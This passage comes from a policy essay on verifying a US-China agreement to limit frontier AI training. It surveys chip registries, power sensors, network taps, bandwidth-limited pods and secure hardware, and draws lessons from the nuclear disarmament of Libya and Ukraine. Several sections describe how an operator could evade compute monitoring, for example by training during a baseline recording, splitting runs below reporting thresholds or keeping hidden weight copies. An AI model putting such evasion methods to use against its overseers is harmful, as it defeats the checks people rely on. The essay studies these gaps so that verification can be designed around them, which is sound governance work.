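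That is a strong result, but it comes from a test on one chip with a tiny model of 168 million parameters. At the same false alarm rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would set off more than 1,100 alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips. Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator that changes its methods to beat it. In two other 2026 studies that Kimpson cites, software that learned from labelled examples identified training 97% and 98% of the time, but did much worse against some disguises missing from those examples.

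Kimpson's method also requires inspectors to record a baseline while the operator does only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may later miss training without giving any sign of a fault. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors review the code during the recording, which would briefly expose some secrets to them.

Network taps copy the data passing through a cable. Taps between chips could capture the numbers the chips exchange during training, but the strongest versions would require companies to redesign the equipment around the chips. It is simpler to tap the cables that leave the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap on every outside link, so that inspectors can replay the recorded questions on a separate cluster and check whether the declared model gives the same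 answers. Although these taps do not directly prevent a secret training run, they make it harder to get the results out, provided that someone also stops people from installing a hidden transmitter.

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical rather than try to detect them. Chips that train a model together have to share updates, while a finished text model mostly receives and sends text. Scher and Thiergart would divide a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow links between them. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, a full set of updates is 200 gigabytes, which takes 200 seconds to send at one gigabyte a second but more than two days at one megabyte a second. The slower link could still carry text for thousands of users. A single pod could train a model alone, but 128 H100s would need about 226 days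 to reach 10^24 FLOP.

Newer training methods make bandwidth limits less effective. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a decentralised project whose computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Waiting 200 seconds at each synchronisation would slow such training by less than a tenth, so a limit of one gigabyte a second, which Ansari says others have proposed, looks too loose. A limit near one megabyte a second would be much harder to get around, but it would also block many services that handle images or video.

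### Chips that report on themselves

Some AI chips already have security features that inspectors might use. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software. With a secret key, the chip can then sign a record of which code and data produced a model. Baker and colleagues expect this approach to leave the smallest margin of error, because with other methods inspectors have to infer from outside what a chip is doing.

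But the party being monitored would have the chip in its hands. Manufacturers designed these features mainly to protect cloud customers, not to withstand attacks by a government with a laboratory. Researchers with small budgets have broken the security of leading companies' hardware, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Companies usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself, so they may have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

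One alternative is to enclose existing chips in a sealed box with a second, simpler processor that monitors them and erases its secrets if anyone opens the box. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to chips already in use. Ansari quotes the idea's designers, who warn that strong physical security "could take several years".

Ansari argues that it is enough for tampering to leave marks on the hardware that inspectors can find later, as a broken IAEA seal does. The hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, because even a powerful state can open and alter chips only one at a time, which is infeasible for thousands of them. The greater danger is a back door that a state adds at the design stage or in the factory, since every chip in the production run would then have it.

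Secure chips could also enforce a limit. In one design, a chip falls to 1% of its normal speed unless an authority regularly renews its licence. That would slow hidden clusters built from such chips, but it would give whoever issues the licences power over other countries' economies. Ansari expects chip-importing countries to resist this, because the United States dominates the supply. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

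### What chip counts miss

A researcher can try out a new training method on a small model, far below any threshold. Baker and colleagues leave such experiments out because they cover only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts some research directly, and inspectors would have to enforce those restrictions mainly by watching people. They could, for example, track where the leading experts work, since only hundreds or thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or chip production. Tracking people will reveal less as AI agents take over more of the research. But the agents need chips too, so heavily automated research would at least appear in the compute accounts as a large amount of inference.

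A developer can also spread a training run across many sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, although it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with frontier models. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could be split into 58 pieces of 10^22 FLOP, each at the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. Inspectors therefore have to add up each developer's computing use across all sites and cloud companies, which requires those companies to share their records.

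An agreement that limits only training allows a developer to run thousands of copies of an existing model to do research. Outsiders who test the developer's public products will not see this internal use. Scher and Thiergart suggest locking a model's weights inside one data centre and then monitoring that site closely. Ansari finds almost no published work on governing inference.

Copied weights are even harder to check for. One terabyte of weights takes nearly 12 days to send over a link of one megabyte a second, so keeping the outside connection slow and monitoring it gives some protection. These measures don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, and they don't address copies made before the agreement began. Inspectors can check that a declared copy is where it should be, but they cannot show that no other copy exists. They can still limit the chips available to run an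 undeclared copy on a large scale.

If the rules require safety tests, inspectors must also confirm that the model they tested is the one in use. A hash of the weights changes if the developer retrains even part of the model. The inspectors would record the hash at the test, and a secure chip would confirm that the deployed model has the same one. They could also run a sample of real users' questions through the tested copy and compare its answers with those the users received. The UK AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic and OpenMined on a pilot that runs safety tests in secure hardware without exposing confidential material. A matching hash confirms only that inspectors tested the right model. Scher and Thiergart note that the science of testing is at an early stage, so the right model may pass tests that miss its dangerous abilities.

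### Employees and inspectors on site

Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom might reveal a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, anonymous reporting and cash rewards. Taiwan's secret nuclear work ended after one deputy director defected. National intelligence agencies have also often told the IAEA where to look.

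Relying on employees to report violations is an uncertain safeguard, however. A government can give the secret work to a small, carefully chosen group and watch them closely, and automation will make such groups smaller. Employees might also fear punishment more than they trust the inspectors' promise of protection. Still, the possibility of such reports makes technical checks harder to defeat, because someone has to tamper with the sensor or forge the log, and that person may report it.

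AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that simple methods would be enough to begin with. Inspectors would work beside employees in laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the equipment by hand, as they do in banks and nuclear power plants. Scher and Thiergart likewise think that more access can often make up for missing technology. But inspectors with that much access could learn a rival's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents could read the records instead and then have their memories wiped, but both governments would have to trust the agents.

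### Which nuclear methods would work

Much of the IAEA's inspection routine would suit data centres. Like the nuclear industry, AI has few suppliers and large, expensive facilities. Inspectors can count chips, seal rooms, install cameras and take random samples. The IAEA visits nuclear plants during construction to check that the building matches its plans, and AI inspectors could visit data centres during construction to look for hidden server rooms.

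Border guards have detectors for plutonium, but chips emit no radiation, so guards would need to open a crate to find them. Chips also leave behind no residue like the uranium traces that survived Iran's renovation of the Kalaye workshop.

Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty also used a sensor that measured neutrons from missile warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that no comparable measurement can reveal in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Kimpson's sensor can show that a chip is training a model, but not whether the model is dangerous. This is another reason to base the binding limit on the amount of training.

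Trade secrets are a larger obstacle to inspecting AI than they were to the IAEA's inspections. Brazil could hide its centrifuges behind panels while inspectors tracked the uranium, but in a data centre the file that inspectors need to check may itself be the trade secret. Governments should find it easier to disclose where their chips are than what the chips are doing, and there is a precedent in the United States and the Soviet Union telling each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

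### What could be ready, and when

Ansari rates how ready 20 hardware methods are, from usable now to speculative, and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are among the least developed. The other two surveys broadly agree, although Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about some methods.

| Method | Judgement of readiness | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and physical counts | Possible within a year (Scher and Thiergart) | Sales records, and inspection methods from arms control |
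| Location checks by signal timing | Two to four years (Scher and Thiergart) | Secret keys in some chips, including the H100 |
| Slow links between pods | Possible with small changes to existing equipment (Scher and Thiergart); speculative if built into chips (Ansari) | Ordinary networking equipment |
| Re-running training records | Needs research (Ansari) | Small-scale work |
| Power sensors | Unsolved technical problems (Baker and colleagues) | Laboratory tests |
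| Network taps | Strongest versions need new hardware (Baker and colleagues) | Small-scale work |
| Secure chips and sealed boxes | Needs research (Ansari) | Commercial features with known weaknesses |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable with little preparation, but of uncertain reliability (Baker and colleagues) | Long use in other fields |

Engineers have begun to build some of these checks. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by the hardware firm Amodo, describes a pilot, on a single rack of H200s, that combines network taps with re-running computations. The start-up Lucid Computing operates racks of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Both projects are tiny compared with a frontier data centre.

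Ansari expects that methods built into chips will take 18 months to four years to develop, and that enough data centres will have the new chips about four years after that. By then it may be too late to impose such features, because Ansari estimates that chip production will stay concentrated enough to do so only until some time between 2032 and 2036.

The two governments would also have to trust the equipment, which is one reason for Chinese and Western researchers to work on it together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), written by a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treats the three as complementary. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity, and finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and consultation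 with officials and industry.

An agreement signed in the next year or two would therefore depend mostly on registries, cameras, inspectors and informants. These are best at finding large sites, so they suit a high limit on training compute. A small hidden cluster would need many months to reach such a limit. As training methods improve, the parties will be under pressure to lower the limit each year. If they lower it faster than inspectors learn to find smaller clusters, the agreement will ban training runs that inspectors cannot detect.

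## Giving up a capability for good

North Korea froze its plutonium plants and Iran put its surplus centrifuges into storage, so both could start again. Libya gave up its equipment. It announced in December 2003 that it would end its nuclear programme, and within nine months everything it had bought for the programme on the black market had left the country. In 2011 rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. Other governments have cited Libya ever since as a reason not to disarm.

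### The secret talks

Gaddafi had sought a nuclear bomb since 1970. By the late 1990s Libya faced UN sanctions for the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, as well as American sanctions. In 1998 the United States and Britain offered to deal with Lockerbie first and the weapons programmes second. The UN would suspend its sanctions if Libya handed over two suspects for trial, which it did in 1999, but the American sanctions would stay until Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

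In March 2003, just before the United States invaded Iraq, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and intelligence chief Musa Kusa told British intelligence that Libya wanted to "clear the air" about its weapons. William Tobey, who worked on President Bush's National Security Council at the time, describes what followed in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (2017). Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, left the talks to their intelligence services. Stephen Kappes of the CIA had no written orders, only a firm condition that the United States would concede nothing until it could verify that Libya was irreversibly disarming.

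The secrecy kept out people who might have wrecked a deal. Bush's secretary of state learned of the talks only in September, and John Bolton, an official known for opposing such bargains, learned of them after they had succeeded. Israel was also unaware of the talks. *They Will Laugh at Us*, the Libya chapter of Pauly's book, recounts how former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak walked into the Geneva hotel where the first three-way meeting was about to begin. A British officer rushed to steer the Libyans to another floor.

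Six months of meetings achieved little. When Kappes first met Gaddafi, Gaddafi angrily denied having any such weapons. But the CIA had infiltrated A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, which was supplying Libya, and knew that a German-owned ship, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts there. In early October the ship was diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers of parts that the ship's papers listed as used machinery.

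Bolton wanted to announce the seizure at a press conference, but Bush and Blair kept it secret and had the evidence shown privately to Kusa. Within two weeks, Libya let in a team of American and British experts. Saif al-Islam later said that this discretion had convinced Gaddafi that the two governments were not looking for an excuse to attack.

The Libyans still admitted little beyond what their visitors already knew. In November Kappes gave Kusa a recording of Khan discussing centrifuges with the head of Libya's nuclear programme. The second team of experts, in early December, saw much more, including designs for a nuclear warhead. Then American troops captured Saddam Hussein, and Gaddafi hesitated again. On 18 December Blair telephoned and promised that Britain and the United States would respond well to a clear statement. The next day Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear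 and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles.

### Why the removal was quick

In January 2004 an American military aircraft flew out of Libya with two tons of uranium hexafluoride, missile guidance sets and the most important centrifuge parts. In March a ship took the bulkier items, including a uranium conversion plant, parts for thousands of centrifuges, 38 tons of the special steel used to make them, and Scud-C missiles with their launchers. The teams also supervised the destruction of more than 3,000 empty chemical munitions.

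Inspectors in Iraq had spent years trying to get information from unwilling officials. In Libya, the officials who dealt with the teams knew of Gaddafi's decision. Donald Mahley, who led the removal, recalled that when the teams asked to see a building, even an undeclared one, their hosts usually took them there quickly.

Libya also had little for inspectors to check. Officials visited ten previously secret sites, according to Ploughshares' *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet*, whereas the IAEA spent about 3,000 inspector-days a year in Iran. By 2002 only one group of nine Libyan centrifuges was working. Removing the equipment reduced the work further, because inspectors have to keep checking a sealed centrifuge for as long as it stays in the country, but can count a removed one just once, when it is loaded onto a ship. Inspectors could also compare Libya's account with what the CIA had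 learned from Khan's network.

The teams still missed several hundred undeclared munitions filled with mustard agent, which the interim government found after Gaddafi's fall. About half of the chemicals that Libya did declare had still not been destroyed almost a decade later. Cooperation and good intelligence had made the nuclear work look complete, but neither guaranteed that Gaddafi had declared everything.

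### Why Gaddafi agreed

Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney credited the Iraq war for Libya's decision. During the 2004 election campaign, Cheney stressed that Libya announced it five days after Saddam's capture. But the capture cannot explain the decision, because Libya had already revealed the most secret parts of its nuclear programme by then. The threat of war is a more plausible explanation, since Libya approached Britain just before the invasion. But Libya had also offered to negotiate over its weapons in 1992 and 1999, when Washington wanted to settle the Lockerbie case first. And Libya paid Khan $100 million to $200 million for a complete enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Gaddafi had good reason to fear American force.

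Sanctions had been hurting Libya for much longer. In 2003 the country produced half as much oil as it had at its 1970s peak. Its oil industry depended on American equipment, and the head of the national oil company described searching junkyards for parts. But Libya's finances were already improving, which counts against this explanation. Oil revenue rose from less than $6 billion in 1998 to an average of almost $12 billion a year in 2000–03. Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who “Won” Libya?* (2006), reply that Libya still needed American technology and investment to modernise its oilfields, and that Gaddafi had sided in 1998 with the officials who wanted to open the economy.

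Jentleson and Whytock think the combination of pressure and reassurance mattered more than force alone. They call it "absolutely crucial" that the United States and Britain repeatedly told Libya they wanted policy change, not a new ruler. Pauly puts even more weight on reassurance. American threats had been credible since 1986, but until 1998 Washington wanted Gaddafi gone, and no concession on weapons could have satisfied it. After that, it still had to persuade Gaddafi that its aim had changed.

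These explanations are compatible. Sanctions gave Libya something to gain, the threat of force made delay more dangerous, and reassurance made confessing less risky. The evidence cannot show how much each contributed, partly because the seizure of the BBC China had several effects at once. It proved that Libya's secret was out, exposed its main supplier and, because of how the two governments handled it, reassured Gaddafi. It also meant Libya had less to give up, because its programme bought most of its technology from Khan and was worth much less once his network had been exposed. Pauly acknowledges that there is less direct evidence of how Libya interpreted the American and British signals than of the signals themselves.

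### Rewards and regrets

The United States lifted its ban on travel to Libya in February 2004, began easing sanctions in April and lifted most of the rest in September. It restored full diplomatic relations in May 2006. Libya had given up nearly all its leverage by then, which should have tempted Washington to withhold further rewards, as in the earlier illustration of payments that fall once a state dismantles its program. Washington continued partly because Bush and Blair wanted to show other governments that disarming brought benefits.

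Many Libyan officials still felt cheated and humiliated, according to the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed them in 2005 and 2006 and reports her findings in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*. The economic benefits were smaller than they had hoped. They had also sought a security guarantee and not received one. However, *From Tripoli to Tehran* (Rashed, 2025) reports that Saif al-Islam told a newspaper in 2003 that America had "committed itself to defend us". Since neither side has published a full record of the talks, we cannot tell whether the Libyans misheard a promise or exaggerated it.

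By 2009 Gaddafi had little nuclear leverage left. That year Libya refused to let a Russian aircraft collect its last 5.2 kilograms of enriched uranium, apparently because Gaddafi was annoyed at not being allowed to pitch a tent outside the UN headquarters in New York. Leaving the uranium in its transport casks for more than three months could have caused a radioactive leak (Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich, *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club*, 2013).

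### The 2011 war

An uprising against Gaddafi began in February 2011. In March the UN Security Council authorised the use of force to protect civilians, and the United States, Britain and France began air strikes, which NATO soon took over. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October.

President Obama's advisers hardly discussed the 2003 bargain before the intervention. Pauly compared several of their memoirs and found that the senior officials argued mainly about preventing a massacre and supporting democracy. Obama recalls that a few younger staff members worried that Iran might decide it needed nuclear weapons to deter an American attack, but the discussion moved on.

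Other governments drew that conclusion within days. A North Korean spokesman said that Libya's disarmament had turned out to be "a mode of aggression". Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, compared Gaddafi to a child who hands something over for a piece of chocolate. Saif al-Islam told Russian television that the lesson was to be strong and never trust NATO, according to the Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya’s Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On*.

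These statements are weak evidence that Libya's example changed anyone's policy. North Korea had already tested two bombs, so it was defending a choice it had made years earlier. Iran signed a nuclear deal four years later, although it insisted on keeping centrifuges. The Libyan example did make some later demands harder to accept. In April 2025 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called for Iran to disarm fully "the way it was done in Libya". Iranian leaders must have heard that comparison as more of a threat than an offer.

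### Would a bomb have saved Gaddafi?

The popular lesson assumes Libya would have had a nuclear weapon by 2011 if it had refused the deal. Some estimates from the time support this. In 2003, Saif al-Islam and the head of the nuclear programme thought Libya was about five years from being able to build one. IAEA inspectors thought Libya was three to four years from starting its enrichment plant.

If the plant had worked, Libya would have had time to spare. At 3 SWU a year each, the low end of the range for Iran's second-generation machines, its 10,000 centrifuges would have produced 30,000 SWU a year. That is enough for six bombs a year at Heinonen's figure of 5,000 SWU each. A plant that started in 2007 could have made the material for the first bomb in about two months.

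But Libya was unlikely to get the plant working. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, concludes that Libya's programme "never even got close". Scientists often missed work, and staff left expensive equipment unopened for fear that the unstable electricity supply would damage it. Libya had received warhead designs but had not begun work on a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer's 2013 study was less dismissive and suggested that Khan's network might have helped Libya overcome its shortage of expertise, but that help was no longer available after October 2003.

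Refusing the deal would also have brought new dangers. The United States and Britain had proof of the programme and could have made it public, tightened sanctions or attacked, as Israel did when it destroyed a secret Syrian reactor in 2007. Libya would therefore probably not have had a bomb by 2011, though even a suspicion that it had one might have made NATO hesitate. Gaddafi's hidden mustard gas munitions could not deter NATO because nobody outside Libya knew about them.

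The other part of the popular lesson is that the West broke its word. No published American commitment from 2003 mentions an internal uprising, and Bush publicly offered Libya a path to better relations. Britain promised in writing in 2006 not to use force against Libya's political independence, but the United States had no plans for a similar agreement (Nguyen 2006, *UK Offers Libya Security Assurances*). Pauly still concludes that Britain and the United States both went back on their assurances. That seems fair, because American negotiators had won Libya's cooperation partly by saying that they did not seek regime change, and they put no time limit on that assurance.

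Gaddafi had foreseen that Western powers might one day support a popular uprising. His son Saif al-Islam told Braut-Hegghammer that this risk was one of the hardest considerations in 2003. The deal did not protect against it, and Libya gave up its programme anyway. The popular lesson is therefore probably wrong about the bomb, but right that Libya had nothing left to bargain with when its partners changed their minds.

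### Sealing chips or destroying them

Parties to an AI agreement would face a similar choice between steps they could undo and steps they could not.

| Step | How the owner could undo it | The other side's confidence | The owner's bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause training | Restart at once | Low, since the chips keep running other work | Almost unchanged |
| Switch off chips under seal | Break the seals and reconnect the chips, in days or weeks | High for those chips, as long as monitoring continues | Mostly kept, but shrinks as the chips age |
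| Ship chips to a third country | Persuade the host to return them | High, if both sides trust the host | Partly kept |
| Destroy chips | Buy or make new ones | High and lasting for those chips | Mostly lost |
| Delete model weights | Use a hidden copy, or train the model again | Low, since nobody can rule out a copy | Uncertain, since the other side may assume that a copy exists |

Destroying chips is the closest equivalent to what Libya did. Inspectors could check the serial numbers, watch a machine shred the chips and never return. Baker and colleagues' estimate of replacement costs implies a price of about $30,000 a chip, so destroying 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion. The owner could replace them only by finding a willing seller or making its own. A country that imports its chips would therefore be giving up much more than one that controls the supply.

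Sealing chips is a smaller sacrifice than destroying them, but it requires more monitoring. If the cameras fail for a week, inspectors have to count every chip again. Seals also leave a short breakout time, since a large cluster could finish a big training run within weeks of being switched back on. Sealed chips also lose value over time. If companies may keep making chips and new ones double in speed every two years, a chip sealed for four years is a quarter as fast as a new one. A state that sealed its chips to keep its bargaining power would have much less of it by then, even if it had neither broken nor renegotiated the agreement.

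Even a developer that honestly deletes every copy of a model's weights can train a replacement, and better methods make that cheaper each year.

A better option for a dangerous model might be to encrypt the weights and split the key between the two sides, so that neither could decrypt them alone. That would preserve the model for safety research and still let inspectors check the declared copy, but it would not deal with undeclared copies.

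### What stays in people's heads

No agreement can remove knowledge. The Stimson Center judges that military strikes in 2025 and 2026 damaged Iran's nuclear plants but left it with the expertise to rebuild them. Libya was unusual because it had so little expertise to begin with. It had money, blueprints and imported machines but could not make the machines work, which suggests that experienced staff are harder to acquire than equipment.

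If the United States and China destroyed their AI chips, their many experienced engineers would still know how to run large training projects, and many of the methods would still be in published papers. Some of those skills would fade with disuse, but a model that can write training code and plan experiments would keep some of its developers' skills available after they had left. Nuclear technology does not store expertise in this way. An agreement that stopped new training but left existing models in use would therefore preserve much of the ability to start again.

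This remaining ability is called latent capability, or latency. In nuclear policy, it means being able to build a bomb without having built one. Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) examines how states bargain with it. A state needs enough capability to make its threat to build a bomb believable, but if it has too much, others stop believing its promise not to. Volpe finds that bargaining works best between these extremes, and that the boundaries depend on how close the state is to producing bomb material.

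The United States and China face the problem at the upper end of that range. Each would know that the other could resume frontier training, so each would struggle to make a believable promise not to. A state with few chips and no frontier developer could easily make a believable promise, but its restraint would matter little.

### A reserve against cheating

Keeping some latent capability could make an agreement between two rivals more stable, because each could respond if the other cheated. Suppose one side secretly runs 10,000 H100s and needs 290 days to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The other has 100,000 H100s under seal and needs 14 days to restart them and 29 days to do the same run. It can finish first if it discovers the cheating before about day 247. If it had destroyed its chips, it would have little chance of catching up.

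The same reserves make an open breakout easier. Each side would know that the other could restart within weeks, and in a crisis both might break the seals for fear of being second. The parties could reduce this danger by making the chips slower to restart, for example by storing them far from their power supplies and network cables. If restarting took 60 days instead of 14, the honest side in the example would have to discover the cheating by about day 201. But both sides would have almost seven more weeks to settle a dispute before anyone could begin training.

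The reserves would also have to be roughly equal and open to inspection. A large reserve on one side would look like preparation for a breakout, and a rival may attack such a capability before anyone uses it, as happened to Iran. Data centres are easier targets than Iran's underground plants, so a state that kept sealed chips as insurance would still depend partly on the other side's promise not to bomb them.

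## Promising security to the side that holds back

Libya disarmed without any published American promise to leave its government alone. Ukraine had insisted on written promises nine years earlier. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine sent its last nuclear warheads to Russia within eighteen months. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

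### The weapons left in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat, helped negotiate the arsenal's removal. In *The Trilateral Process*, Pifer (2011) counts 176 intercontinental missiles that could carry 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers armed with nuclear cruise missiles, and about 2,500 shorter-range tactical warheads.

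Ukraine gave up the tactical warheads first. President Leonid Kravchuk stopped the transfers to Russia in March 1992 because Ukraine could not tell whether Russia was dismantling the weapons. He resumed the transfers after Russia agreed to let Ukrainians watch the dismantling. In early May, Kravchuk told reporters in Washington that about half of the warheads had gone. The next day he said that all had gone except those of the disputed Black Sea Fleet.

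It was less clear who could use the strategic weapons. Both governments said that launching a missile from Ukraine required orders from the Russian rocket forces' headquarters and from the Ukrainian president. American officials assumed that Russian troops also guarded the bunkers that held spare warheads and the bombers' warheads. In autumn 1993 they learned that all the guards were Ukrainian. Russian officers were not particularly worried, since they had served with these men in the Soviet forces, but they had removed the firing devices from the stored warheads as a precaution.

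### Fuel for warheads

Ukraine wanted security, payment for the uranium in the warheads, help with the cost of dismantling them, and a say in how it was done. Mariana Budjeryn, who wrote the history *Inheriting the Bomb*, says in Arms Control Today's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (2022) that Ukraine also wanted Russia to recognise that the weapons were Ukraine's to give up.

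Ukraine and Russia reached a deal on their own in September 1993, but it collapsed almost immediately. The two sides disagreed, among other things, about whether Ukraine had promised to transfer "all" the weapons, a word a Ukrainian adviser had reportedly deleted from the text. In November the Ukrainian parliament approved a nuclear arms reduction treaty on conditions that suggested Ukraine had to eliminate only 42% of its warheads. By then the United States had decided to broker a deal itself.

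Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) in Moscow. As a first step under its annex, within ten months Russia would deliver reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium and Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads, about a tenth of its strategic arsenal. The United States advanced Russia $60 million of its planned payments for Russian uranium, so Moscow did not have to finance the first deliveries. The United States also promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling. Russia forgave hundreds of millions of dollars of Ukrainian debt for oil and gas, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

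Under the published text, the remaining warheads would leave "in the shortest possible time". The presidents had privately agreed on 28½ months, and Ukraine transferred the last warhead by 1 June 1996, on schedule. The exchange was easier to carry out than the Agreed Framework with North Korea, because Russia could deliver fuel in batches and each side could count what it had received. Ukraine could have stopped shipping warheads if the fuel had stopped arriving. It had no similar way to enforce the other side's security promises, which had to last long after the final warhead had gone.

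### The six promises

Ukraine received those promises on 5 December 1994, the day it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The text, the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), has six numbered points. Budjeryn's reappraisal, *Promises undelivered* (EPIK, 2026), notes that hardly anyone outside Ukraine paid attention at the time, apart from those who had worked on the deal.

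| Promise | Where it came from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders | The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 | Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more regions in 2022 |
| 2. Not threaten or use force against Ukraine, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows | The UN Charter | Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022 |
| 3. Not use economic coercion to gain advantages from Ukraine | The Helsinki Final Act | Russia held up Ukrainian imports in 2013 to discourage a trade deal with the European Union |
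| 4. Seek immediate UN Security Council action if Ukraine faces aggression with nuclear weapons | Existing promises to members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | A conventional invasion did not trigger it |
| 5. Not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it joins a nuclear-armed state in attacking a signer or its allies | Existing promises to members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Russia has made nuclear threats but has not used the weapons |
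| 6. Consult if a question arises about these commitments | New | Russia stayed away from the consultation in March 2014 |

Only the sixth promise was new. James Baker, the American secretary of state in 1992, at first opposed any assurances because he feared that every former Soviet republic would ask for them. An adviser, James Timbie, pointed out that Ukraine would automatically receive the nuclear promises when it joined the treaty, and later suggested adding others from the Helsinki Final Act. Baker agreed on the condition that the United States take on no new obligations.

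The consultation clause requires very little. It sets no deadline and does not specify who should call a meeting, what the meeting should produce or what happens if a signer refuses to attend. The fourth promise is flawed because it depends on the Security Council, where Russia can veto any action.

### Assurances and guarantees

American officials wrote "assurances" because "guarantees" suggested a duty like the one the United States has to its NATO allies. They also wanted a political document rather than a treaty, which would have needed Senate approval. Ukraine proposed a treaty on security guarantees in July 1993, and the Americans firmly resisted.

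The distinction exists only in English. The Russian and Ukrainian titles use words that mean "guarantees", and all three versions are equally valid. The English text also uses "obligation" for the promise not to use force and mostly "commitment" for the other promises, while the Russian text uses *obyazatelstvo* for both. Pifer says in reporter David Averre's *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can’t Make Same Mistake with Putin* (2026) that he was instructed to get both delegations to state on the record that they understood the word in its English sense.

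Ukrainian negotiators knew they had not obtained what they wanted. When they asked what Washington would do if Russia broke its word, the Americans replied that they would not send the 82nd Airborne, a paratrooper division, but would "do things". The two sides never worked out what those things would be. According to Pifer, the question did not seem urgent because Yeltsin accepted Ukraine's right to exist within its 1991 borders.

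Soldatenko (2023), in *Constructive Ambiguity of the Budapest Memorandum at 28*, argues that the signers made the memorandum ambiguous on purpose so that each could achieve its main goals. The loose wording of the early Iran deals led to quarrels within months, but the ambiguity in Ukraine's case did little harm for years because it concerned what the United States and Britain would do if Russia attacked.

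Article 5 of the NATO treaty commits members to help an ally under attack but lets each decide what action to take. Allies believe this commitment largely because the United States keeps troops in Europe and plans and trains with their armies. Ukraine had no such legal commitment from the United States, and no American troops were stationed there.

### Russia's breaches and the response

Russian troops took over Crimea in February and March 2014. Ukraine invoked the consultation clause, and the signers arranged to meet in Paris on 5 March. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was in the city but did not attend. The American and British ministers issued a statement supporting Ukraine's sovereignty. Russia then armed, paid and directed militias in eastern Ukraine and secretly sent its own soldiers to fight beside them.

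Russia's government offered several justifications. President Vladimir Putin suggested in March 2014 that the revolution in Kyiv might have created a new state, with which Russia had signed no binding documents. Lavrov later claimed that the memorandum obliged Russia only not to use nuclear weapons, but the first three promises contradict this. When Putin launched the full-scale invasion in February 2022, he invoked the right of self-defence. The second promise makes an exception for self-defence, but Ukraine had not attacked Russia. Russia vetoed a resolution in the UN Security Council, and the following week 141 states in the General Assembly voted to deplore the invasion as aggression.

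Britain and the United States responded to the 2014 attack with sanctions, training and supplies, and greatly increased their help after 2022. This did not stop the aggression (Aberystwyth University, *Ukraine peace deal will hinge on security guarantees*, 2025). Budjeryn criticises both governments for hardly mentioning the memorandum when they sent aid. They could have presented the weapons as keeping a promise, which would have shown other states that disarming brings some protection. The United States also stayed out of the main talks on eastern Ukraine, leaving them to France and Germany, which had not signed the memorandum.

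### Could Ukraine have kept a deterrent?

Many people have concluded that Ukraine should have kept its nuclear weapons. Some officials in the first Bush administration thought so at the time, because a nuclear-armed Ukraine could better resist a resurgent Russia. Budjeryn accepts that Ukraine could have gained control of the missiles with some effort. Ukraine also had a factory that had built some of them.

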